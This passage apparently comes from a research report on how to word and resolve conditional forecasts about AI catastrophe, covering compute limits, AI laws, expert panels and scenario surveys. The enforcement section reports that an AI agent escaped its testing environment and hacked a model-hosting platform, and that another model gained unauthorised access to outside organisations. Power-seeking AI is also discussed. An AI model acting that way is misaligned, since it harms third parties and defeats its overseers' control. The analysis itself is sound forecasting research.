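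Local limits on data centres are at the other extreme. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states in November 2026, and opponents won nearly all of them. Suppose one measure limits any new data centre in a county to 50 megawatts of electricity.

The argument for counting the measure relies on a literal reading. Any legal limit is enough, local governments are explicitly included, and the measure limits how much hardware a company can run in that county. The voters' motives don't matter on this reading. Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, which was copied from a Metaculus question with a 2026 deadline, lists the environment in its background text among the concerns that might lead to such limits.

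The argument against depends on what "available to" means. A company that can't build in one county can build in the next or rent capacity elsewhere, so the law has not limited how much compute it may have. A limit on electricity is also not quite a limit on computing, since chips that are twice as efficient would do twice the work on the same 50 megawatts. The title of the question with the 2026 deadline refers to the total capacity that individuals or companies "are allowed to have", which fits this narrower reading. That question resolved no, but this is weak evidence for the narrower reading, because whoever resolved it may not have considered local planning rules.

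The narrower reading makes more sense of the question, and forecasters appear to have adopted it. If any county's limit counted, a yes by 2050 would be almost certain. Yet Metaculus showed a forecast of 39.9% for STQ236, close to an earlier 41.9%, after the question with the 2026 deadline had resolved. Whoever resolves the question could still read it literally. Someone who had said that compute restrictions would halve the risk of extinction would then have to halve their estimate because one county had capped the size of its data centres.

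### Existing laws and proposals

The European Union's AI Act shows that enforcement can begin long after adoption. The EU adopted the law in 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, began to apply in August 2025. But the European Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines for another year, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A question about whether the EU "has regulated" advanced AI could therefore have resolved yes two years before anyone could enforce the regulation.

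Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These powers apply to any company that offers a covered model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

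The EU's AI Act faced its first enforcement test almost at once. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman told reporters on September 11 that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies and had sent them formal requests for information after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on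 December 6 and that formal proceedings could open that month.

Whether that counts as enforcement depends on how the question writer defines it. A condition requiring the Commission to have used its powers would already be met, but one requiring a fine or a recall would not. Capacity is another obstacle. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's projected staff and budget appear inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

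It is also unclear whether the Act covers testing, the stage that matters most for catastrophe. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the lawyers are right, the Act applies to the models that companies sell but not to the stronger ones they are still testing, which might be the first that people lose control of.

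The Act also sets a compute threshold. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. A developer may exceed the threshold by any amount as long as it meets these duties, but forecasters can easily mistake the threshold for a compute limit. In comments on a draft report for California's policymakers, LawAI, a research group that studies AI law, says compute thresholds are the best option for now but warns that a law nobody updates may soon stop covering the systems it was written for.

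California adopted a law on frontier AI (the most capable models) in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They satisfy a condition that only requires a law to be adopted, and they bind important companies, since several leading developers are based in California. But California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for those companies, and disclosure reduces the risk only if somebody acts on the information. Neither law limits how much compute a company may have, so neither would count under STQ236.

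Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would go much further, outlawing AI far more capable than people and pausing advanced AI development. It is still a bill, so it meets none of the four definitions. Even if Congress passed it, STQ236 might resolve no, unless the ban worked by limiting hardware. The ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue.

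British ministers want an international agreement on AI before they introduce a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office proposes a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It has four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves the public good. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the United States and China on board. The G20 is a sensible forum for this because both countries are members, but its leaders usually issue political declarations, which don't provide for inspections or penalties.

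The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty from outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training through caps on compute and ban dangerous research. Its lead author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlined a similar plan in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Scher proposes an international body to monitor AI development, with penalties that range from sanctions to the destruction of a violator's infrastructure, but concedes that it would be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

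| Case, as of early December 2026 | Adoption | Enforcement | Reach | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Under way, with information requests to two companies | Companies that offer models in the EU; testing is in dispute | Unknown |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Penalties exist but are small | Large developers, including several of the leading ones | Unknown, probably modest |
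| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | No | American developers, if it passes | Possibly large, if other countries follow |
| Manchester Compact | No | No | Depends on the United States and China | Depends on the final terms |
| Draft treaty with compute caps | No | Monitoring and sanctions, on paper | The leading developers, if both powers join | Large, if inspectors can verify compliance |
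| County limit on data centres | Yes | Probably, through ordinary planning law | Almost none | Negligible |

The claim that "governance is strong" is already true if it means that a major jurisdiction has adopted binding rules for advanced AI, and arguable if it means that regulators are enforcing those rules. It is false if it means that the rules bind every important developer, because no binding agreement covers both the United States and China. Nobody can yet say whether the rules have made catastrophe less likely, so the claim can't yet be judged by that standard.

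### What forecasting sites require

A treaty condition can be much harder to meet if countries must ratify the treaty and not just sign it. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, for example, but neither has ratified it. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* concerns a treaty that both countries have signed, and forecasters gave it 35% by 2030 and 70% by 2040. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both to be parties, which normally means that they have ratified the treaty, and forecasters gave it 19% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The forecasts come from different dates, so some of the gap may reflect changing views about AI.

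A treaty that only "monitors" AI development would satisfy either question, so even ratification could fall well short of a halt. Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a small market that stood at 23% for the end of 2033, has the strictest criteria. The agreement must be binding or enforced, and it must halt training above some threshold or set limits strict enough to prevent AGI. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all adopt it, or some of the major powers must adopt it and commit to stopping everyone else, using sanctions or export controls and credible threats of stronger action. The agreement must also include real enforcement mechanisms, such as inspections or controls on chips. The market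 resolves no if the intention to enforce is unclear.

That covers adoption and reach thoroughly, but for enforcement it requires only that the machinery exist, not that anyone has used it. The EU had an AI law for two years before it could fine a provider of a general-purpose model, and a moratorium could be in force for as long before its first inspection. The draft treaty with compute caps would probably qualify on the day the major powers adopted it. The Manchester Compact would not qualify, because its current terms don't halt or limit training.

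Questions about American law vary just as much. An expired Manifold question about federal limits on large training runs could be resolved by an executive order, a statute or a binding agency rule. The licensing law that STQ236 probably excludes would have counted, but the county measure that STQ236 might include would not. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* required controls aimed explicitly at frontier AI, with an effective date between November 2025 and July 2026. Requiring an effective date is a simple improvement because it rules out laws that a government has announced but not yet put into force.

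A few questions depend on more than the text of a law. One Manifold market on a global slowdown by the end of 2027 requires at least two of three things: an international agreement, voluntary slowdowns by major labs, and substantial regulatory barriers in major countries. These must also materially change the pace of development. An effect on pace is easier to observe than an effect on risk, but a slower pace lowers the risk only if people use the extra time well.

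Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* comes closer to measuring whether governance works. One of its options is a moratorium that "appears to be working", with AI development sharply curtailed worldwide. But the market is void if AI has killed everyone, so it only compares explanations for survival. It can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is under a moratorium, because that estimate has to include worlds in which the moratorium failed.

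Another approach is to write the whole treaty before making the forecast. Manifund's *Forecasting Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* describes a project whose condition is the "signing or implementation" of a specific text. That text would ban large training runs and dismantle large clusters of AI chips. Forecasters can read the full terms, which removes most of the doubt about scope. But a country could sign the treaty ten years before implementing it, or might never implement it.

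A follow-up question could measure enforcement more directly: if a compute cap takes effect, will any leading developer break it, or find a loophole that makes it nearly meaningless, within three years? The answer would depend on what inspectors found. If a developer hid an illegal training run, the cap would look effective, and weaker inspections would make this more likely.

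## Letting experts decide whether the condition holds

Anyone who uses a benchmark score, a death toll or a treaty as a proxy must choose the threshold years before the facts are known. They could instead choose only the judges, who would decide once the evidence arrives. The case for this is strong because "alignment is hard" and "the response was adequate" are themselves judgements. A panel that meets in 2040 will know which methods people tried, how well they worked and which accidents had ordinary explanations.

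Such a panel could avoid many of the mistakes that result from fixed criteria. It could disregard a failed test if a routine fix soon solved the problem, and it could consider effort, which incident counts omit.

Legal systems use both methods. Anyone can check whether a driver broke the speed limit, but a court has to decide afterwards whether someone drove carelessly. Lawmakers keep the vaguer offence because they can't list every way of driving badly.

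### Who decides, and how

The simplest method is to survey experts. The expert behind OX30 imagined asking the safety team leads at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and ARC, a nonprofit that researches alignment, what would happen if somebody trained an AGI with existing techniques. The expert would be alarmed if the leads put the chance of extinction at 95%. McCaslin and colleagues kept the survey but lowered the threshold, so OX30 resolves yes if, in 2030, the median lead gives more than a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" trained with existing techniques would lead to extinction within 20 years.

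The prompt for LQ70 was that alignment is difficult according to a metric obtained from AI safety researchers. The question resolves yes if either of these happens:

- At the beginning of 2070, the leaders of top alignment organisations put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2100 above 10%, taking the median answer. An organisation is "top" if alignment is part of its mission and its budget is in the top quarter of the field.
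- By 2070, somebody proves that alignment, or another problem central to it, is computationally intractable, meaning roughly that no computer could solve it in a reasonable time. A panel of experts judges whether this has happened.

VL70 relies on a panel for its main judgement. Among the questions that forecasters rated slowly, only VL70 combines high spending, hard alignment and political neglect. Its prompt describes a world in which AI earns a lot of money, alignment is "a real problem" and most systems built to be economically useful would be dangerous. Politicians give the problem little attention because they care more about remaining competitive. More than 20% of computing power is outside the United States and Europe.

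Under the criteria, a three-year period begins when the world's cumulative spending on compute for machine learning reaches $1 trillion in 2022 dollars. VL70 resolves yes by 2070 if both of these hold in that period:

- More than half of a panel "strongly agree" that alignment appears to be difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous. The people who led Open Philanthropy in 2022 nominate the panel.
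- In no year does the US Congress mention "AI safety", "AI alignment" and closely related terms about as often as it mentioned Covid and pandemics in 2021, or more often. "About as often" means within 20%.

The criteria replace revenue with spending and drop the requirement about computing power outside the United States and Europe. The comparison with Covid also sets such a high bar for political attention that Congress could debate AI safety regularly and still count as neglecting it, so the panel's vote would probably decide the question.

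A single named judge is easier to consult than a panel. MD30 resolves yes if, by 2030, Joe Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that an AI with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness exists. Carlsmith wrote the definition the question uses, so he is well placed to say what it covers. If he is unavailable, a panel decides instead.

HP27a, which resolves in 2027, is about alignment turning out easier than expected. Its prompt was a great technical feat, either a clever way around the alignment problem or a breakthrough in interpreting large language models. It resolves yes if Chris Olah, or a panel Olah nominates, believes that interpretability has progressed at or above the 80th percentile of expectations. It also resolves yes if a panel of alignment researchers agrees that some approach to AI has no substantial alignment problems now and would have none if scaled up,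 and a system using that approach matches the best results of 2023 on a test of language, Atari games or object detection. The scaling requirement matters because few people would see an alignment problem in a program that only finds objects in photographs.

STQ205, the question about OpenAI and superintelligence, relies on the developer's own judgment. OpenAI must declare that it has met the goal it announced on July 5, 2023, or express "very high confidence" that it has solved the core technical challenges. The company had said that a solution would include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Its agreement would be a much better test than an announcement, but the criteria only quote this standard and don't require anyone to check whether it has been met.

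Finding new judges for every question takes a lot of work, so some forecasters have proposed a standing body. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list of questions suggested to Open Philanthropy, outlines a "resolution council" that could use its own judgement on questions with no other source of answers. One question is about the council's best estimate of how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, which China may never publish.

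Forecasters had launched a similar council in 2019. They planned to start with at least five members from different organisations, all with technical training in AI, who would decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. A public record of verdicts would guide later cases, much as precedents guide courts. Forecasters could then study the council's past decisions, which they can't do with a panel that has never met.

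The organisers also wanted the council to answer questions about what people could have done. Suppose someone in 2000 predicted that, by 2020, a program could teach itself to play Othello better than any human. If the techniques existed by 2020 but nobody had tried to build the program, the prediction would be judged wrong under literal criteria. A council could instead consider whether a team would have succeeded if it had tried. The same question matters for alignment, because a problem may remain unsolved because people neglected it rather than because it is hard.

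### When the condition is a forecast of the outcome

LQ70 is close to circular. Forecasters are told to suppose that experts in 2070 put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, and then to estimate how likely catastrophe is. A forecaster who fully trusts those experts has to answer more than 10%, whatever they think about alignment. (The answer could be slightly lower if the outcome being forecast is extinction, since the experts' figure also covers permanent collapse.) A forecaster who gives the experts no weight should repeat their original estimate. The answers therefore mostly measure trust in experts, and reveal little about how the difficulty of alignment would lead to catastrophe.

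The survey's date causes another problem. If alignment were so hard that AI killed everyone in 2055, nobody would be left to hold the survey in 2070, so it leaves out some of the worlds in which hard alignment mattered most. The experts' risk estimate also depends on more than how hard alignment is. If governments had banned advanced AI because nobody could align it, the experts might put the risk at 2%, and alignment would look easy.

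In LQ70's defence, the trees project was looking for events that would change people's estimates, and news that well-informed people were still worried in 2070 might well do that, so the survey is a reasonable warning sign. But it doesn't help establish how much of the risk is due to alignment being hard.

Better wording can remove much of the circularity. OX30 asks what would happen if somebody trained a powerful system with existing techniques, so a ban on training would not lower the answer. The question still calls for a forecast of extinction, but only of extinction after that training. VL70 does not ask for a probability of catastrophe at all.

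LQ70's alternative criterion, a proof of intractability, isn't circular either, but it might have little bearing on how hard the problem is in practice, because such proofs usually concern a problem's hardest cases. For example, delivery companies plan good routes every day, though nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best one.

A panel is also less useful when the question is about risk itself. *AI safety forecasting questions* makes this point about a question on the risk of takeover from a single training run. A panel could resolve the question, but that would partly defeat the purpose, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters.

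### Whether a panel only moves the vagueness

VL70's panel has to interpret the vague word that the question writers were trying to replace. One member may think alignment "appears to be difficult" because nobody can do it, and another because it costs more than companies want to pay. The statement also combines two claims, so a member who thinks alignment is difficult but most commercial systems are safe can't agree with it.

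A panel's vote gives a definite result, though people may still disagree about what it means. Howard's clairvoyant couldn't say whether alignment is hard but could count the votes. It would help to ask the panel something more specific, such as whether several well-funded teams had worked for five years without finding a method that the panel's members would trust with a system smarter than themselves.

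Questions about progress "relative to expectations" can also depend on experts remembering what they expected. Under MD35, the leaders of Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, are to judge in 2035 whether progress in interpretability has reached the 90th percentile of what they expected in 2022. People tend to misremember their old expectations as closer to what happened, and the criteria include no record of what the leaders expected. The question writers could have asked the leaders in 2022 to describe a 90th-percentile outcome.

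### Who chooses the experts

The choice of experts can determine whether alignment counts as difficult. Most of the experts interviewed for the trees project put the risk of extinction from AI above 10%, so their median would have passed LQ70's threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, the median was 3% among experts and 0.4% among superforecasters, so neither group would have passed it.

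LQ70 surveys the leaders of alignment organisations, who may lean towards saying that alignment is hard. People seldom devote their careers to a problem they consider easy, and these organisations may find it harder to raise money if they say the danger has passed. OX30's safety leads may feel the opposite pressure, because most of them work for companies that would be embarrassed by a high number. JL30 has a more obvious conflict of interest, because part of it asks the leaders of alignment organisations how much alignment research, including their own, has reduced the chance that somebody builds unaligned transformative AI.

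A question writer can reduce these problems by naming the judges in advance, publishing their existing views and including people from both sides. The criteria could even require a majority of the concerned members and a majority of the skeptics. That would make a yes more convincing, but the two sides might never agree.

The adversarial collaboration asked whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide the answer. Both groups gave a yes a 5% chance. A yes would cut the median concerned participant's estimate of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but would leave the median skeptic's at 0.1%. The skeptics may have distrusted the panel, but their estimates also had little room to fall. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the changes in estimates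 may mostly reflect how closely participants expect the chosen experts' opinions to follow real changes in risk.

Surveying experts from other fields may not solve the problem. Another question was whether, in a hypothetical survey of 100 evolutionary biologists, complex systems researchers, neuroscientists and anthropologists, at least 40% would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. For the median member of each group, the answer had no value of information. The evidence is weak because participants spent at most ten minutes on this forecast, but outsiders' opinions may not matter much to people who have already studied the subject.

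### Predicting what the experts will say

When a panel decides whether the condition holds, forecasters have to predict the panel's ruling as well as the facts. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that alignment is hard at 40%, and the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 1% if it isn't, which gives an overall estimate of 8.6%. If the panel is always right, P(U|c), the probability of catastrophe given that the panel rules alignment hard, is 20%.

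Suppose the panel has a 20% chance of being wrong, whether alignment is hard or easy. It will say "hard" 44% of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), and when it does, it will be right about 73% of the time, so P(U|c) falls to 14.8%. If the panel would say "hard" whatever the facts, P(U|c) returns to 8.6%. P(U|c) differs across the three cases even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI are the same in each.

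One concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration asked who would judge what counted as demonstrating convergent instrumental subgoals, and called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because the probabilities depended so much on the answer. The question was about a count of peer-reviewed examples, so even a proxy that looks objective can depend on an unnamed judge. Other proxies also make people forecast irrelevant things, such as press coverage. A panel is a worse choice than a proxy only if its opinions are less closely tied to the truth than the proxy is.

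Opinions can also be useful evidence. Of the collaboration's questions due by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimated probability of existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6% if it happened.

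For the skeptics, the condition was that in 2030 the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance, and would raise their own estimate of existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

| Question | Percent of maximum value of information, median concerned participant | Same, median skeptic |
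|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Superforecasters raise their estimates to at least 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |

Rosenberg and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is normative influence, in which people defer to their social or intellectual peers. The other is informational influence, in which people see that others whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds and infer that surprising new information has come to light. The researchers think informational influence is more likely, but they haven't yet separated the two.

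If the experts are right, a panel's verdict can replace evidence that nobody can describe in advance, which is the main reason for having a panel. But if people are mostly deferring to their peers, a group could change its members' forecasts without learning anything new about AI. Researchers could test for deference by asking people how they would respond if their peers changed their minds without new evidence.

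### Expert-judged questions on forecasting sites

Metaculus tells question writers to focus on objective facts that are "not a matter of opinion", and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. A question about a panel can meet this standard, because how the members voted is a fact. McCaslin and colleagues posted CX50 on Metaculus and Manifold, even though a panel has to judge the world's response to the disaster. But questions about expert opinion seem to be uncommon on these sites. Of the 47 alignment questions McCaslin and colleagues collected there, only one was about how AI developers see alignment work or the risks of AI, compared with four of the 25 in their own set.

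There is little evidence on whether questions judged by experts are annulled or disputed more often than others. FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasting systems, says that Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other issues, and that disputes about resolution are widespread on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Both claims cover questions of every kind, so they don't show how questions resolved by expert panels compare with those resolved by fixed thresholds.

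Expert-judged questions have an extra way to fail, because somebody has to assemble the experts, possibly decades after the question was written. Metaculus annuls a question if events overturn one of its key assumptions, and it doesn't score annulled questions. If nobody assembled VL70's panel, forecasts that depended on the panel's verdict would probably go unscored, even if alignment had plainly turned out to be hard.

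## Conditioning on a described scenario that nobody will resolve

Forecasters can answer a question even if nobody will resolve it. Some researchers therefore keep the condition people have in mind, describe it as carefully as they can, and don't plan to resolve it.

The best argument for conditioning on a described scenario is that the forecast answers the question that was asked. Suppose a minister wants to know how likely catastrophe is if alignment is hard. The probability of catastrophe given a bad benchmark score in 2030 answers a different question. To use it, the minister would have to know how strongly bad scores correlate with alignment being hard, which brings back the vague condition that the benchmark was meant to replace.

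A checkable condition is also less useful than it seems. For decades it would let people score only P(c), but the minister asked about P(U|c). Without a checkable condition, however, the minister may never learn whether the conditional forecast applies.

### A chain of premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The premises concern "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans, and have a strategic understanding of how power works.

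1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing something like $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
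6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's third premise, about difficulty, is that creating systems that are "practically PS-aligned" will be "much harder" than creating misaligned ones "which are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". PS stands for power-seeking. A practically PS-aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually met.

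Alignment is "hard" here if building an aligned system is harder than building a misaligned one that people would still want to use. Carlsmith gives the example of house-cleaning robots that might kill people's cats. If nobody could fix that, aligning the robots would be very hard, but the premise would be false for them because few people would buy them. The premise could still be true for a system that took only an extra year to align, if a tempting misaligned version took a month. Benchmark scores and death tolls don't measure this difference in difficulty.

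The conditional form also avoids a problem that spoiled one of the trees project's questions, where "no aligned AGI" was true even if AI research had stalled. Carlsmith's third premise is conditional on people being able to build APS systems and having strong reasons to. Restatements can lose this condition. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, turns the premises into unconditional claims, so readers must decide what the claim about difficulty means in a world where nobody can build such systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces the comparison of difficulty with the claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, and notes that its claims are not identical to Carlsmith's. The new claim could be true even if alignment were easy, since one careless developer would be enough.

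Carlsmith's numbers imply a conditional forecast. The first three premises have a joint probability of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 20.8%, and the report's overall estimate of catastrophe was about 5%. The probability of catastrophe given hard alignment is therefore about 5 / 20.8, or 24%. (Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022.)

The relative risk is 4.8, which equals the ceiling of 1 / P(c) because the chain includes only catastrophes in which every premise is true. Carlsmith acknowledges that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, so the estimate is a lower bound. To find out how much hard alignment matters, a forecaster would also need the probability of catastrophe if the third premise were false, which the chain leaves out.

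Carlsmith doesn't think the premises are precise enough for a prediction market. He invites others to operationalize them, but warns that overly precise versions could artificially narrow the scenarios. He concedes that two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, though one person can at least stick to one interpretation.

Carlsmith's first premise allows APS systems to arrive at any date up to 2070, so people who disagree about the later premises may do so partly because they assume different dates. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about the report, put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% if APS systems arrived by 2035, because there would be little time for alignment research or for society to react to warnings.

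### Scales of difficulty

A scale removes the need to decide where "hard" begins. Sammy Martin's 2023 scale has ten levels, ordered by which techniques would be enough to align advanced AI. At the first level, systems turn out aligned more or less by default. At the second, training them on human feedback is enough. Higher levels need increasingly ambitious research, and at the tenth, alignment is impossible in practice.

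Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, also from 2023, describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, developing advanced AI could plausibly lead to catastrophe, but a lot of scientific and engineering work could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control systems much more capable than people, so nobody should build them.

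On scales like these, P(U|c) depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose a forecaster gives Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and puts the risk of catastrophe in them at 1%, 10% and 60% respectively. The overall risk is 17.3%. P(U|c) is 60% if "alignment is hard" means only the pessimistic scenario, but about 24% if it also includes the intermediate one. A forecaster who reports all six numbers doesn't have to choose between these definitions of "hard".

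Anthropic's scenarios are flawed as conditions because they partly describe the outcome. In the optimistic scenario, safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so P(U|c) is low by definition. Martin's levels are better here because they depend on what it would take to align a system, and people might still fail to do what an easy level requires. But they assume that techniques fall into a single order, so a problem that needed a theoretical breakthrough but very little engineering would be hard to place.

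### Written scenarios

Researchers can also describe a possible future in a page or two and ask people to suppose it has arrived. The largest exercise of this kind, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), is about economics rather than catastrophe. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

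Respondents read three scenarios describing what AI could do by the end of 2030 in research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. A capability counted only if AI could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios did not specify how widely AI would be adopted, so respondents could suppose that regulation or habit kept capable systems out of use.

| Scenario | Software work AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of annual US growth, 2025–2029 |
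|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Better than every human freelancer | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The economists' median unconditional growth forecast was 2.5%. Weighting their three conditional forecasts by the scenarios' probabilities also gives about 2.5%. This is consistent with the law of total probability, although medians across many people don't have to satisfy it. The groups differed more about the distant future. For 2045–2049, the median growth forecast under the rapid scenario was 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among the AI experts.

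This design can separate disagreement about which scenario will happen from disagreement about what would follow from it. In economists' growth forecasts to 2030, the first kind made up 0.3% of the total variance and the second 16.1%. Nearly all the rest was individual forecasters' own uncertainty. By that measure, about 98% of the disagreement was over what AI would do to the economy rather than how fast AI would improve.

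Two economists may have pictured different worlds when they read about rapid progress, and the analysis would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues acknowledge this but say the effect was probably limited. Respondents explained their forecasts in writing, and those who departed from the scenario usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

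That is reassuring about the disagreement, but less so about whether respondents used the condition as written. If many of them assumed that robotics would lag, their forecasts are for a milder scenario than the one described, and they might have predicted more change if they had accepted what it said about robots.

No real future will match all the details of a scenario. The survey therefore asked which description a panel of experts would most often choose as the best match at the end of 2030. As a result, the rapid scenario covers everything from slightly more than moderate progress to systems far beyond those it describes. The scenario's probability is also almost checkable, since somebody could convene such a panel.

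A summary can easily leave out the qualification "best match". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on LEAP, a three-year project that used similar scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance. A reader objected that 28% was the chance that this scenario would be the closest of the three, not that it would come true, and the institute agreed to correct the wording.

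LEAP had actually asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, which differs from the probability that each scenario would be the most popular. Someone certain that 28% would choose slow, 50% moderate and 22% rapid should give the slow scenario no chance of being the most popular. The 2026 survey avoided this problem by asking directly for the probability that each scenario would be the most popular.

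### Forecasts as parts of a model

A conditional forecast can also be useful as a description of how somebody thinks. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes work with Rajashree Agrawal that treats these forecasts as parameters of a person's private model of the world. An expert first guesses that an event U is roughly 10% likely, then estimates the probability of a related event and the probability of U with and without it. If the related event is 20% likely, and U is 33% likely with it and 8% likely without it, then U should be 13% likely, so the expert learns that the first guess didn't fit their other beliefs.

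The trees project's software prompted forecasters to remove such conflicts. Molly's method keeps them, on the grounds that an event must be informative if thinking about it changes someone's mind about U. This can mislead. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and, after thinking about an event, gives U a 20% chance whether or not the event happens. The method's formula compares each conditional forecast with the original 10%, so it gives the event a positive importance score. That score reflects the benefit of thinking about the event, even though learning whether it happened would not change the forecast.

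Two people may also divide the world differently. In Molly's example, Arjun thinks in terms of "institutional competence", so two questions about government crises are nearly the same to him, while Bernice considers each crisis separately. Molly suggests that people forecast on each other's trees of questions and then discuss the differences. A condition such as "alignment is hard" can go in such a tree without resolution criteria, as long as the person using it can explain it.

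Other models are written down for anyone to use, and forecasts can supply their inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the default inputs of a model by Epoch AI, a research group, with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Epoch's range for annual growth in spending on training was 34% to 91.4%, while the superforecasters' was 6.4% to 11%. Both ranges can eventually be compared with actual spending. A model of catastrophe could combine inputs like this one with others that nobody can check, and readers could at least see which inputs can be checked.

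### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Without resolution, forecasters have less reason to try hard. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's report on existential risk proposes a remedy called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's judgements:

1. Organisers recruit forecasters with excellent records and divide them at random into separate teams.
2. Both teams consider the same question, such as the probability of catastrophe if alignment is hard.
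3. Each team predicts the median of the other team's answers.
4. The organisers score these predictions as soon as both teams have answered, which may take days instead of decades.

The aim is to make honesty the best strategy. If a forecaster expects the other team to study the question carefully and report what it believes, the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth should also be a good prediction of the other team's answer. But the teams could also score well by agreeing in advance to answer 10% to everything, or by all settling on an obvious round number without thinking. Karger and colleagues say the rules have to make such strategies impractical or unattractive.

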